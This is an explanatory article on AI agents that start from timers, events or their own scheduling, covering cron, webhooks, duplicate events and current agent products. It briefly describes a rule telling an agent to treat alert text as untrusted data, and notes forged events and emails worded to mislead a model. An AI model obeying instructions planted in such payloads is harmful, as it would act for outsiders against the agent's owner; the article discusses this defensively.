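# Scheduled, triggered and event-driven AI agents

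## What it means to start an AI agent without a prompt

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal by using tools such as email, code or a browser. Scheduled, triggered and event-driven agents begin work without anyone typing a request at that moment. They start when a clock reaches a set hour, an email arrives, a programmer changes some code or a monitoring system raises an alert, and some can schedule their own later work. Software has run on timers and events for decades, but it has mostly followed fixed rules, whereas an agent reads what comes in and works out what to do about it.

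Suppose the head of support at a small online shop gives an AI agent the instruction "triage new complaints and refund small ones". She connects it to the complaints inbox and the payment system, switches it on and goes on holiday. Nine days later, at 3 a.m., a customer writes to say that an $18 mug arrived cracked. While nobody at the shop is awake, the agent reads the message, finds the order, judges that $18 is small, refunds the money and replies with an apology.

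The arrival of an email is the *trigger*, the condition that starts the agent. The support lead's sentence is the *saved instruction*, text that a person stored in advance and that the agent receives each time the trigger fires. The customer's message is the *payload*, the data that comes in with the event. A *run* lasts from the firing of the trigger to the end of the session, and this one is an *unattended run* because no person is watching it. The lead is the *configurer* because she wrote the instruction and chose the trigger. She is also the *owner*, the person now answerable for the automation. If she changes jobs and a colleague takes over the inbox, he becomes the owner of an instruction he did not write. The customer, who may not know that an agent exists, is an *outside sender*, someone whose message fires the trigger but who is neither configurer nor owner.

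Some of these terms vary by product. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a guide for people who build agents in Copilot Studio, calls the configurer the "maker" or "author". In Copilot Studio, the payload can include the maker's instructions as well as data about the event.

### Four acts in one request

Suppose the lead had been at her desk, read the email and typed "refund this customer $18 for the broken mug". With that line she sets a goal, chooses the moment (now), supplies the content the agent needs, and authorizes the payment. We rarely notice that these are separate acts, because one person performs all of them in the same few seconds. When the agent starts at 3 a.m. without a prompt, they no longer happen together.

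| Act | Typed at the desk | The 3 a.m. refund |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The lead | The lead, nine days earlier, for all complaints at once |
| Choosing the moment | The lead | The customer, under a rule the lead set |
| Supplying the content | The lead | The customer, plus the shop's order records |
| Permitting the action | The lead, for this refund | The lead, in advance, for "small" refunds; the agent judges that this is one |

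The last row is awkward because the lead never said how small "small" is, so the agent decided where her permission ended. She could have set a maximum amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a state revenue department whose agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees where the rules allow. With a cap like that, the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as small, but it still has to judge whether the complaint is genuine, which is usually harder.

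Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, separates the goal from the permission. When a trigger fires, the agent carries out the saved instruction as its assignment. But the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the owner's account stored the text ahead of time. The text is "not live user input", and it cannot count as approval or consent for anything the agent does during the run. On this view, the lead's sentence sets the agent's task but does not approve any particular refund.

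Researchers who study proactive assistants, which help before the user asks, divide the request in much the same way. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) separates who acts, when to act and how much to act. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) distinguish what work to pursue, when to start and process it, and how far to go without the user's confirmation. They also found some evidence that these are different skills when they tested 23 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each. How well an agent did the work correlated only weakly with how well it timed the work (r = 0.31) and with how closely it kept to the degree of independence the user wanted (r = 0.34).

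The same team put scenarios to 30 people. Participants often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent did the work overnight, even if the result needed correcting. Their trust fell sharply after the agent misjudged just once how far to go on its own, even when the outcome was correct. A study this small, based on scenarios, is weak evidence about real support desks. Still, it suggests that people can welcome work they did not ask for and object to an action they did not permit, which is hard to explain if timing and permission are the same thing.

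This scheme has no separate entry for whoever supplies the content. That hardly matters for a personal assistant working through its user's own files, but it matters more for an agent that handles a complaints inbox, because anyone who has the address can write to it.

### Why anyone would give up the prompt

With a typed request, a person who is present performs all four acts. The argument for giving that up is mostly that it saves effort. Harrison Chase, chief executive of LangChain, which sells software for building agents, made this argument in *Introducing ambient agents* (January 2025). With a chatbot, Chase wrote, the user has to open the chat window and send a message every time there is work to do, and can hold only one conversation at a time. Each job therefore takes some human attention before the agent starts. If the shop gets two hundred complaints a day, someone has to open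 each one and ask the agent to handle it.

Chase's alternative was the "ambient agent". Ambient agents "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", potentially handling several events at once. Unlike chat agents, they can be triggered by things other than human messages, and many can run at the same time. In a later talk, recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Chase added that people who send a chat message leave if the answer takes too long, which limits how many steps the agent can take. Nobody is waiting for a background run, so it can plan, check its work and call many more tools.

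Chase insists that ambient does not mean fully autonomous, and describes agents that notify the user of an event, ask a question when stuck, or submit a proposed action for review. One example in the talk is refunding customers who email in, where Chase wants a human to approve at least some of the refunds when the agent is new. The support lead skipped that stage. Her agent is ambient in LangChain's sense, but she chose to let it pay refunds while she was away, which the definition does not require.

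### Four kinds of start

A run can begin in four ways: a person types a request, a timer fires, an event occurs outside the agent, or the agent set up the run during an earlier one. Typed requests are still the norm. In September 2026, Oh and colleagues described both research and deployment as largely reactive, with work starting from a user's request.

With a timer, the person who configures the agent chooses when it runs as well as its goal. If the lead had told the agent to go through the inbox every morning at nine, no customer could have made it run at three. But she would not check the circumstances before each run, and the agent would work through whatever was in the inbox at nine.

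When an outside event starts an agent, another person or program determines when it runs and often supplies the content. This may be a customer, a programmer proposing a change to shared code, or a monitoring tool reporting a fault. Timers should be treated separately when the question is who can influence a run. A customer can send text to an agent that runs every ten minutes, but needs an event trigger to decide whether and when it runs. Microsoft groups timers with events, listing "a set amount of time passed" beside the creation of a file or the completion of a task. That is reasonable as engineering, and the distinction can blur in practice. Chase notes that many ambient agents run on a schedule to check for new events.

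In the remaining case, the agent schedules its own next run, which is called *self-scheduling*. For example, the refund agent might ask the customer for a photograph of the mug and schedule a run on Friday to check for the reply. The agent, not a person, chooses the day, and it may also write the instruction that Friday's run will receive. In that case, both the timing and part of the goal come from a previous run.

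An agent that merely wakes up often is easily confused with a self-scheduling agent, which picks when to run and may have a definite goal. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, most of them AI companions or assistants with memory and scheduled wake-ups. They found a common pattern in which human-written code sets the wake-up, often with a timer that goes off while the user is away. The model then decides what to do, such as revising its notes about the user, writing something about its own day or sending a message. The human therefore picks the moment but leaves much of the goal open.

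A single agent can start in several of these ways. Anthropic's example is a code-review task that runs every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and on every newly proposed change. The owner can also press "Run now". This is halfway between starting with and without a prompt, because a person is present and chooses the moment, but the goal is already stored.

### Acting only when asked

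One proposed difference between a tool and an agent is that a tool acts only when someone asks. IBM distinguishes assistants from agents partly on this basis, saying that assistants "require defined prompts to take action". An assistant can therefore build a table comparing two things but cannot decide on its own to build one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar limit at the lowest of its five levels, where an agent acts only when a user explicitly invokes it or approves its suggestion.

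By this test, the support lead turned a tool into an agent by connecting it to an inbox, even though the model and its abilities did not change. That is a reason to doubt the test, and other tests ignore how the work starts. In his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by whether they carry out actions. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result for a person to use or discard, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent calculates the same thing and then carries it out. By that standard, a program that emails the lead a list of suggested refunds every night is a tool, although nobody asks for the list, while a chatbot that issues a refund on request is an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses three criteria, none of which concerns who started the work: affordances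 (the means to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It treats agency as dangerous only when all three are present.

Older accounts of software agents placed more importance on how an agent starts. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposed a formal definition to separate autonomous agents from other programs, and discussed persistence, the idea that an agent keeps running and decides for itself when to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts timing, waiting and deliberate inaction as part of an agent's behaviour, as well as its actions. Both ideas apply to agents that choose when to act, whereas the refund agent runs when an email arrives.

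Acting unasked is therefore a poor definition of an agent, but it matters because only a typed request guarantees that at least one person knows, at the time, that a run is starting and roughly what it is for. Much thinking about agents takes this knowledge for granted. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stated that agents begin with "a command from, or interactive discussion with, the human user". The developer Simon Willison praised this description as delightfully clear, but Anthropic's own scheduled tasks no longer fit it.

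The autonomy scale has the same gap. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever, human or AI, "issues an initial request for the agent's services", and they measure autonomy by how far an agent is designed to work without that user's involvement. Under this definition, it is unclear who the user is at 3 a.m. The customer sent the message, but he was asking a shop for his money back. The lead did ask for the agent's services, but that was nine days ago and not about any particular complaint. The researchers compare their five levels by keeping one typed request fixed and varying what happens after it, so the scale is little help with runs that begin some other way.

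### The question of human origin

An action has a *human origin* if it can be traced to an identifiable person's decision. The refund is easy to trace to the lead, who wrote the instruction, and to the customer, who sent the email. It is harder to tell whether such a link is meaningful or only provides a name for the record.

Microsoft says agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions", which would make every refund the lead's doing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes money about to move "without any human having decided that it should", and argues that once an agent takes over decisions within a scope, the human only designs the scope and handles exceptions. Both descriptions are accurate in the case of the cracked mug. They differ over whether designing the scope counts as deciding what happens inside it.

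Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, including the timers that woke them. These builders understood the mechanism but still felt that the agent made its own choices, which the researchers summarised as "the wake-up was theirs, the choice was the agent's". Nine of the ten described their agents as romantic partners, so they are not typical of people who automate refunds, and their feeling that the agent chose does not prove that it did. But the shop has a similar split between setting up the agent and deciding what it does in each case. The lead decided that customers with small complaints should get their money back, but she had no part in the decision to refund this customer and hears about the mug only after the $18 has been paid.

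## Timers, event rules and workflow automation before AI agents

Before language models, the support lead would have had to replace "small" with a figure and name the exact payment command, because the software could not have interpreted the word. Many of the mechanisms that start agents today come from that older kind of automation, and so do many of the ways those mechanisms fail.

### Cron

Cron has started jobs on Unix computers since the 1970s. Each job occupies one line of a file called the crontab, with five fields for the time and date followed by a command. One example in Paul Vixie's manual page, *crontab(5)*, begins `30 4 1,15 * 5`.

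| Field | Allowed values | In the example | At 4:30 a.m. on Friday 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0–59 | `30` | Matches |
| Hour | 0–23 | `4` | Matches |
| Day of month | 1–31 | `1,15` | Does not match |
| Month | 1–12 | `*` (any) | Matches |
| Day of week | 0–7 (Sunday is 0 or 7) | `5` (Friday) | Matches |

Cron compares every line with the clock once a minute. The minute, hour and month must all match. If one of the two day fields is an asterisk, the other decides whether the date matches. If neither is an asterisk, a match in either is enough, so this job runs on Friday the 4th even though 4 is not in its list of dates.

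Cron runs the job on the 1st, the 15th and every Friday. In December 2026 that means six runs, on the 1st, 4th, 11th, 15th, 18th and 25th. Most people would probably read the line as "the 1st and the 15th, if they are Fridays", and on that reading the job would not run that month, because both dates are Tuesdays. Not every version of cron follows the same rule. In Dillon's cron, a 1 in the day-of-month field combined with a 5 for Friday means the first Friday of the month.

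A cron job set to `*/35` in the minute field runs at 0 and 35 minutes past each hour, not every 35 minutes. When the clocks go forward, cron skips jobs set for the missing hour, and when they go back it runs jobs in the repeated hour twice. Anthropic's Claude Code uses the same five fields and the same either-day rule, so anyone who schedules that agent can make the same mistake about Fridays.

### Event-condition-action rules

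Cron starts jobs only at set times. To start work in response to events, database researchers developed rules that run when data changes. *Active Database Systems* (Paton and Díaz, 1999) illustrates the need for them with a railway that wants to add coaches to a train if few seats are left a month before departure. An ordinary database only answers requests, so its administrator has to either put the check into every booking program, where it ends up scattered and hidden, or write a separate program that counts the seats at intervals. The separate program wastes computing power if it runs too often, and if it runs too rarely, the railway turns customers away before it adds the coach. An *active* database needs neither workaround because it monitors the seats itself.

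It does this with event-condition-action rules. The event is the happening that the rule responds to, the condition is a test of the circumstances, and the action is what the database does if the test succeeds. One rule in the survey warns an air traffic controller about approaching aircraft:

- **Event:** an aircraft's recorded position changes.
- **Condition:** another aircraft is now less than 5,000 units away, and was more than 5,000 away before the change.
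- **Action:** send the controller a message.

If the condition didn't include the earlier distance, the controller would get a new message at every position update while the aircraft stayed close.

Paton and Díaz treat the clock as one source of events among several. In their terms, a cron job is a rule whose event is a time and which has no condition. Rules can also wait for combinations of events, but it can be unclear which events belong together. Suppose the shop wants to act when a complaint arrives and a photograph follows, and a customer sends two complaints and then one photograph. The survey describes four policies for this. The database can pair the photograph with the latest complaint, with the earliest, with each of them separately, or with both together as a single event. All four are workable, but someone who wrote "complaint, then photograph" probably hadn't considered which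 one they wanted.

### Polling and webhooks

A database can monitor its own records, but the shop's orders, email and payments usually run on different companies' systems. To detect an event in another system, software can check that system repeatedly (*polling*) or arrange for it to send a message when the event happens (a *webhook*).

With polling, the delay depends on the interval between checks. If a program checks the inbox every ten minutes, an email waits five minutes on average and ten at most. The program makes 144 checks a day, many of which find nothing, and halving the delay means doubling the checks. Polling recovers well from failure, because an email that one check misses is still there for the next. But the program can miss anything that appears and disappears between two checks. It also needs a record of what it has already handled, and if it loses that record, it may work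 through the whole inbox again.

With a webhook, the receiver gives the sender a web address, and the sender posts the details of each event to it, usually within seconds. If the receiver is down at that moment, the event may be lost. The code-hosting service GitHub does not automatically resend failed deliveries, according to its *About webhook delivery failures*. Messages can also arrive out of sequence. Fourthwall's *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices*, written for developers who connect to its online shops, gives the example of a notice that an order has changed arriving before the notice that it was created. Anyone who discovers the address can also send forged events, so GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends a shared secret that lets the receiver check where a message came from.

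Both companies suggest backing up webhooks with a scheduled job that looks for anything missed, so event-driven systems often use a timer as well.

Webhooks also limit how long a receiver can take to respond. On GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version of GitHub, the receiver has 30 seconds to answer before GitHub counts the delivery as failed. An agent may need many minutes, so the receiver has to acknowledge the event before starting the agent. If the run then crashes, the sender still lists the event as delivered.

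### When the same event arrives twice

Suppose the payment company Stripe notifies the shop of a payment, the shop processes it, and the shop's reply gets lost. Stripe can't tell this apart from a notification that never arrived. It can either give up, and risk the shop never hearing of the payment, or resend the notification, and risk the shop processing it twice. Stripe keeps resending for up to three days, according to *Stripe webhooks*, a guide from Hookdeck, which sells webhook software. Engineers call this *at-least-once delivery*.

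A tutorial on the programming education site freeCodeCamp describes a case where the receiver has several steps to complete and the fourth fails. Stripe cannot tell how far the receiver got, so it resends the whole event and the first three steps run again. The customer gets two confirmation emails and the database gets a duplicate record.

Repetition does no harm if an operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 72 degrees is idempotent, but refunding $18 is not. The refund becomes safe to repeat if every attempt at it carries the same identifier, called an *idempotency key*, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. *How are failed webhooks retried*, from the messaging provider Bird, describes such an identifier on each webhook the company sends.

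The shop could keep a table of the events it has handled. When an event arrives, the software looks for its identifier in the table. If it finds the identifier, it stops; otherwise it adds the identifier and pays the refund. This fails if the software crashes between adding the identifier and paying, because the next attempt will find the identifier and stop. *Stripe Webhooks in Production*, a developer's blog post, recommends recording the identifier and doing the work in one database transaction, so that the database saves both or neither. That works for the shop's own records, but the shop's database cannot undo a payment at another company, so the refund request needs its own key. If the payment company receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first and pays nothing more.

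Even then, the keys catch only repeats of the same event. According to the blog post, Stripe can send two different events about one change. Likewise, if a customer writes twice about one mug, the two emails have different identifiers. A key based on the order number would catch the second email, but someone has to think of using it beforehand.

### Rules for people who do not program

IFTTT, short for "if this then that", let people who had never written a program create event rules. A user picks a trigger and an action from menus, connects the accounts involved, and switches the rule on. IFTTT called these rules recipes and later applets. A basic recipe has a trigger and an action but no condition. By April 2016 IFTTT supported 297 kinds of device and online service and offered more than 200,000 recipes, many of them written by users. Zapier and Microsoft Flow, now Power Automate, work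 on the same principle.

Blase Ur and colleagues did much of the early research on trigger-action programming. Huang and Cakmak's *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015) describes a 2014 study in which Ur's team asked people what they wanted a smart home to do, and found that if-then rules could express every request that needed programming. People who then tried to build a given set of rules, some with several triggers, got them right about 80% of the time. For *Trigger-Action Programming in the Wild* (2016), Ur's team collected and characterised some 200,000 IFTTT recipes, which showed how far the idea had spread beyond the laboratory. Mi et al. (2017) followed IFTTT for six months and found that connected devices made up 52% of its services but only 16% of applet usage.

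Because these rules run with nobody watching, an 80% success rate is worse than it sounds. Much of the later research concerns the confusion between events and states.

A system can treat the trigger in the rule "if it is raining, close the skylight" as an event (*it starts raining*) or as a state (*it is raining*). If rain falls from two o'clock until five, the event version closes the skylight once, at two. If someone reopens it at three, it stays open and the rain comes in. The state version can act at any time until five, so it may close the skylight again after three. If the action is "send me an email" instead, the event version sends one email, while a state version that checks every minute sends about 180.

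Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people online when such rules would act. For "if it is raining", 18 expected the action exactly when the rain began, 19 within a minute and 17 within ten minutes. Only 6 thought the action could happen at any time during the rain. But for "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", also a state, 46 chose "any time". People also disagreed about what happens when a state ends. For a rule that turns on the lights if it is raining, 18 people said the lights would never go off without another rule or command. 31 people said this when the trigger was a doorbell.

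In a second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40 degrees Fahrenheit. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the thermostat up, and only six also wrote one to turn it off again. Another task was to send an email on days when the user got to work on time. Half the participants wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which almost never fires because the user would have to arrive at the exact moment the clock turns 9:00.

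Nearly all of these participants were new to IFTTT, and experienced users may do better. But Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, found similar difficulties. They sorted the bugs in such rules into ten classes, to do with control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They then showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of them with bugs, and asked what the rules would do. For most of the classes, people found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour when it had a bug. Someone who cannot predict what a faulty rule will do is unlikely to notice the fault by reading it.

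Zancanaro et al. (2022) found that writing WHEN for events and WHILE for states helped people tell them apart. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still describes confusion between the two as common among non-programmers.

An instruction to an agent can contain the same ambiguity. "Refund customers whose complaints are still open" describes a state. If the shop's agent runs every ten minutes and pays a refund without closing the complaint, the instruction will still apply to that customer on the next run. Unlike a simple rule, an agent might notice the earlier refund, but only if it checks for one.

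### Recipes that let outsiders in

A recipe can do exactly what its user wanted and still be unsafe. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues labelled every trigger and action by who may see the information (secrecy) and who can influence it (integrity). They counted a recipe as potentially unsafe if it could pass private information to a wider audience or let less trusted people influence something more trusted. Of 19,323 unique recipes, 49.9% were potentially unsafe. For example, a recipe that saves email attachments to an online folder could copy a stranger's malicious attachment to all of the user's connected devices.

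That figure is a better guide to what could happen than to what is likely to happen. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb and colleagues (2020) examined 732 applets that 28 people had installed, considering details such as the titles users had given them. Just over 3% of the applets could realistically leak something harmful, and 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk. The sample is small, but I see no reason to prefer the earlier, larger figure as an estimate of harm, because the labels ignore how much harm a violation could do. For example, a recipe that sets a phone's wallpaper to the newest photograph in an online forum breaks the integrity rule because any stranger who posts there can change the wallpaper, even though the stranger can do nothing else.

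### From a fixed call to an open instruction

That limit held because the action was fixed. An outside sender could influence the payload, and so the picture or order number the action used, but could not change the action itself. Workflow platforms such as Zapier, Make, n8n and Power Automate have loosened this limit by adding first language models and then whole agents.

Without a model, the shop's workflow might call the payment company's refund function whenever an email arrives with "refund" in the subject line and the order cost $20 or less. The lead can read this rule and know every action the workflow could ever take. But the rule only matches a word and can't interpret the email, so it misses a customer who writes "my mug came in pieces" and refunds one who writes "I do not want a refund" in the subject line.

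A language-model step fixes much of that. The model reads the email and labels it "damaged", "late" or "other", and the workflow then refunds the customer, sends a tracking link or forwards the message to the lead. The model may choose the wrong label, and a customer may word an email to cause that mistake. But whatever the email contains, the workflow can only take one of the three actions the lead wrote.

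An agent gets the instruction "triage new complaints and refund small ones" and a set of tools, and decides during the run which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs. The lead can still list the tools, but not everything the agent might do with them. Five tools and at most ten calls allow more than 12 million sequences, without counting the different amounts and addresses the agent could fill in.

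An AI agent can use the same trigger as a traditional scheduled job. A crontab entry has five time fields followed by a command, and Claude Code can use the same five fields to schedule a prompt. If a user sets up a repeating task without a prompt, the agent gets a built-in one, which Anthropic describes as continuing unfinished work, dealing with review comments and failed tests, and doing "cleanup passes such as bug hunts" when nothing else is waiting. The built-in prompt also sets limits, such as not starting new initiatives outside that scope, but nobody could predict from it which lines of code the agent will change.

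People who configure agents can keep some of the certainty of older rules by leaving the condition fixed and letting the agent choose only the action. For example, the workflow and the refund tool can both enforce a maximum refund.

Duplicate events are harder to handle with agents, however. When a fixed rule receives the same email twice, it makes the same refund request twice, and the payment company can recognise the second request by its key. Two agent runs may read that email differently. One might refund the $18 while the other sends a new mug, and the key on the refund request won't prevent the mug from being sent. The shop therefore has to catch the duplicate before the second run starts. But if the first run crashed halfway, the customer may not get an answer unless the second run goes ahead.

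## How a triggered agent run works, from event to result

Most products that connect triggers to agents have appeared since late 2024. Many offer similar triggers, but they differ in how they handle a run that starts late, starts twice or never starts.

### Products since 2024

Microsoft announced autonomous agents for Copilot Studio in October 2024 and opened them to public testing a month later. These agents could start in response to an event, such as a new email, instead of a chat message. OpenAI gave ChatGPT scheduled tasks in January 2025. In September it added Pulse, which did research overnight and gave the user a morning briefing without being prompted. Two coding agents released in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, worked on tasks in the cloud and returned proposed changes. A programmer still had to assign each task but no longer had to watch the agent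 work.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, spread very fast in early 2026. According to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*, 60,000 GitHub users starred the project within 72 hours, and one developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, followed on 5 March 2026. Its changelog entry *Automations* introduced agents that run on schedules or on events from services such as Slack, GitHub and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff. Jonas Nelle, who leads Cursor's work on such agents, said that humans remain involved but "aren't always initiating". On 14 April Anthropic launched a similar feature, called routines (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026). It has since renamed them "scheduled tasks", although many run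 on events and have no schedule.

Cursor then extended the idea with Projects, launched on 10 September. Lindh writes in *Introducing Projects* that it keeps context over months of work and does recurring work without a prompt. Rollouts, released on 23 September, follows a code change until customers are using it. If something gets worse, it "acts to restore a healthy state", Lalkaka writes in *Bots for the last mile*. In October Cursor released the tools it uses to build such agents, so other teams can define their own in code.

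Usage figures are scarce. TechBriefly's *Cursor launches Automations to trigger AI coding agents* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that the system runs hundreds of automations an hour. Even 200 an hour would be 4,800 a day, but the estimate may cover all of Cursor's customers or only its own staff. *Build agents that run automatically*, by Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, reports that Bugbot, an older Cursor agent that reviews proposed code, starts thousands of times a day. Both figures come from Cursor, and they count runs without measuring how much of the work was useful.

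### From the alert to the endpoint

Anthropic suggests using scheduled tasks for *alert triage*, in which an agent investigates a fault before the on-call engineer gets to it. Suppose the online shop's programmer sets this up in Claude Code. His monitoring tool raises an alert when more than 50 checkouts fail within five minutes, and the saved instruction is "investigate the alert in the payload, find the cause and open a draft fix". One evening a colleague changes the code for discount vouchers. At 3:07 a.m. the number of failed checkouts passes 50.

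The programmer can make a mistake before the run even starts, by choosing the wrong event. Cursor's *Automations* guide lets a PagerDuty trigger fire on a new incident, an acknowledged incident, a resolved incident, or any of these. With the last option, an ordinary incident that is opened, acknowledged and then resolved starts three runs, and the third investigates a problem that somebody has already solved.

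The shop's monitoring tool sends a request to the task's *endpoint*, a web address that starts this one task. The request contains a secret token and can include up to 65,536 characters about the alert. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the endpoint replies with a link to the new session without waiting for the agent to finish.

If that reply gets lost and the tool tries again, the shop gets two runs. Claude Code's endpoint has no idempotency key, so every successful request creates a session, and the programmer would have to catch repeats before they reach the endpoint. OpenAI's workspace agents, which businesses build in ChatGPT, do accept such a key. According to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, a second request with the same key gets the original outcome and adds nothing to the queue. Cursor describes a similar key, but only for automations that one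 of its Projects set up.

### Filters and hourly caps

A filter decides which events start a run. Claude Code's filters apply to *pull requests*, proposals to merge a change into the shared code, and can select them by properties such as title, label or branch. All the conditions in a filter must match. One option compares the whole title with a pattern, so `hotfix` doesn't match a pull request called "hotfix for login", but `.*hotfix.*` does. This mistake is hard to spot because the expected run never starts, so there is no failed run to notice. For alerts, the monitoring tool has to do the filtering, here with the threshold of 50.

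The programmer could also check the circumstances with ordinary code before the agent starts. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can execute a small script first and cancel the run if nothing has changed. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* recommends this for jobs that check something every few minutes, since otherwise the user pays for the model even when there is nothing new to report.

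Caps on how many runs can start protect the shop from a runaway bill, but they are most likely to matter when the most is going wrong. At launch, Anthropic allowed 5, 15 or 25 routines a day, depending on the user's plan. The caps are now hourly, with a limit of 30 starts per task and 100 starts through the endpoint across all of an account's tasks. If a broken database sets off 40 alerts in an hour and each one calls the shop's task, the first 30 start runs and the last 10 get an error with a time to try again. The "Run now" button counts towards the same 30, so an engineer who gets up to help may not be able to start a run either. Claude Code drops GitHub events over the cap until the hourly window resets.

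OpenClaw can merge events instead of refusing them. It can watch a continuous stream of text, such as an error log, and start a run when certain lines appear. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, each of these jobs has at most one run in progress and one batch waiting. Lines that arrive during a run, or within 30 seconds of the last trigger, join the waiting batch. Forty alerts might lead to three or four runs, each with many alerts to read.

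Batching seems better suited to a single fault with many symptoms, because the agent receives the alerts together, whereas each of the 30 Claude Code sessions would receive only one. But OpenClaw cuts a batch off at a maximum size, 16,384 bytes by default, so the agent might never receive the alert that explains the rest.

### A fresh session and a copy of the code

Claude Code now opens a new cloud session and clones the repository, making a full copy of the shop's code. An alert run starts from the repository's default branch, usually the main line of development, unless the instruction names another version. If the programmers have added to that branch since they last updated the live shop, the agent will read code that differs from the code that failed.

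Cloning also requires a working connection to GitHub. If the connection has expired, the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects, and after 72 hours it turns itself off. The monitoring tool would still raise alerts, but no agent would investigate them.

The session then receives the saved instruction and the payload. Claude Code labels the alert text as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved instruction says to. This mainly defends against someone who has obtained the token, but it also affects legitimate alerts. The programmer's instruction works because it mentions the payload. If he had written only "find the bug and fix it", the agent would treat the alert as background and might look for some other bug.

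A fresh session starts without any memory of earlier conversations, so the instruction has to supply whatever the payload and the code do not. Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad instruction. Its better version names the server, the account to log in with, the command to run and the web page that should respond. The person writing the instruction knows which server issue they mean when writing it, and can easily forget that the agent will not.

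At 3:09 the same fault sets off a second alert, this time from the payment system, and Claude Code opens a second session. Neither session has any information about the other. One agent might undo the voucher change while the other adds a missing check to it, leaving the engineer with two drafts that cannot both be merged. The programmer can tell the agent to look for an existing draft first, but the second run won't find one if it looks after two minutes and the first run takes twelve.

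Related events can instead go to the same session. In April, Anthropic said that Claude would open one session for each pull request and feed later comments and test failures into it. According to the current guide, however, every event gets its own session, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent runs. OpenAI lets the caller attach a "conversation key" to each request, and requests with the same key continue the same conversation. If the monitoring tool used the incident number as the key, both alerts would reach one agent, provided the tool had linked them to the same incident by 3:09.

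### Investigating and proposing a fix

The agent reads the *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were running when the error occurred, and compares it with recent changes to the code. The trace leads to the voucher-handling code, which changed the evening before. The agent then queries the shop's logs through a connected tool.

If the login for that tool has expired, a Cursor run continues without the tool and notes the failure on the run's page. Hermes Agent checks many of its connections before it starts. If a tool named in the job has never connected or its login has been revoked, Hermes Agent sends one alert and doesn't call the model. A nightly report built from the logs would be worthless without them, so it is better not to start that run. There is a case for continuing with alert triage, because the code alone may reveal the cause, but the reviewer needs to know that the agent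 never saw the logs.

The agent writes a fix, saves it on a separate branch and opens a draft pull request that links to the alert. The on-call engineer can then read a proposal "instead of starting from a blank terminal", as Anthropic puts it. Pertschuk and colleagues describe nearly the same setup at Cursor, where a PagerDuty incident starts an agent that reads the logs, looks for recent changes and sends the on-call engineers a proposed fix. They write that it has "significantly reduced" their response time, but they give no figure and are announcing their own product. The claim is plausible, but a wrong diagnosis could also waste an engineer's time, and nothing published so far shows how often that happens.

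A run can also end before the agent has done the work, for example with a reply like "I'll look into the logs next". In a chat, the user can then tell the agent to go ahead, but in an unattended run no one is there to do so. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, OpenClaw therefore gives the agent an "unattended run contract" stating that no one is available to clarify or approve and that its last reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a question. If the reply still looks like a progress report, such as "on it", OpenClaw prompts the agent once more for the actual result, according to its *How automations work*.

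### The record of the run

Claude Code saves every run as a session that the owner can open later, and lists past runs beside the task. A failed run is labelled "Error", and a run has no label if its session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. An unlabelled run may still not have done its job. If the agent couldn't reach the logs or gave up on the fix, that appears only in the transcript. Archiving the session of a successful run changes its status to "Cancelled", so a run with that status may have succeeded.

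Other products try to make the status more informative. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the notes for a 2026 release, describes separate statuses for whether the agent ran, whether its result reached anyone and whether the whole request was completed. A run that fixes the bug but cannot post its message to the engineers no longer counts as a full success. Hermes Agent makes a similar distinction and also lets the agent report its own failure by putting a marker on the first line of its reply. This helps when the agent knows it has failed, but not when it fixes the wrong bug and believes it has succeeded.

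When a task fails every hour, people tend to stop reading the warnings. Hermes Agent sends one alert per error and a reminder after six hours if the job is still failing the same way. OpenClaw switches off a recurring job after ten failures in a row and tells the owner how to restart it. For the alert task, I would want the reminders without the automatic switch-off, because a disabled task won't report the next time the checkout breaks.

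### Late, missed and interrupted runs

An event starts the alert run, but runs started by a timer use much of the same machinery. Suppose the programmer also has a task that reviews the day's code changes every morning at nine. The four products handle problems with such a task differently.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
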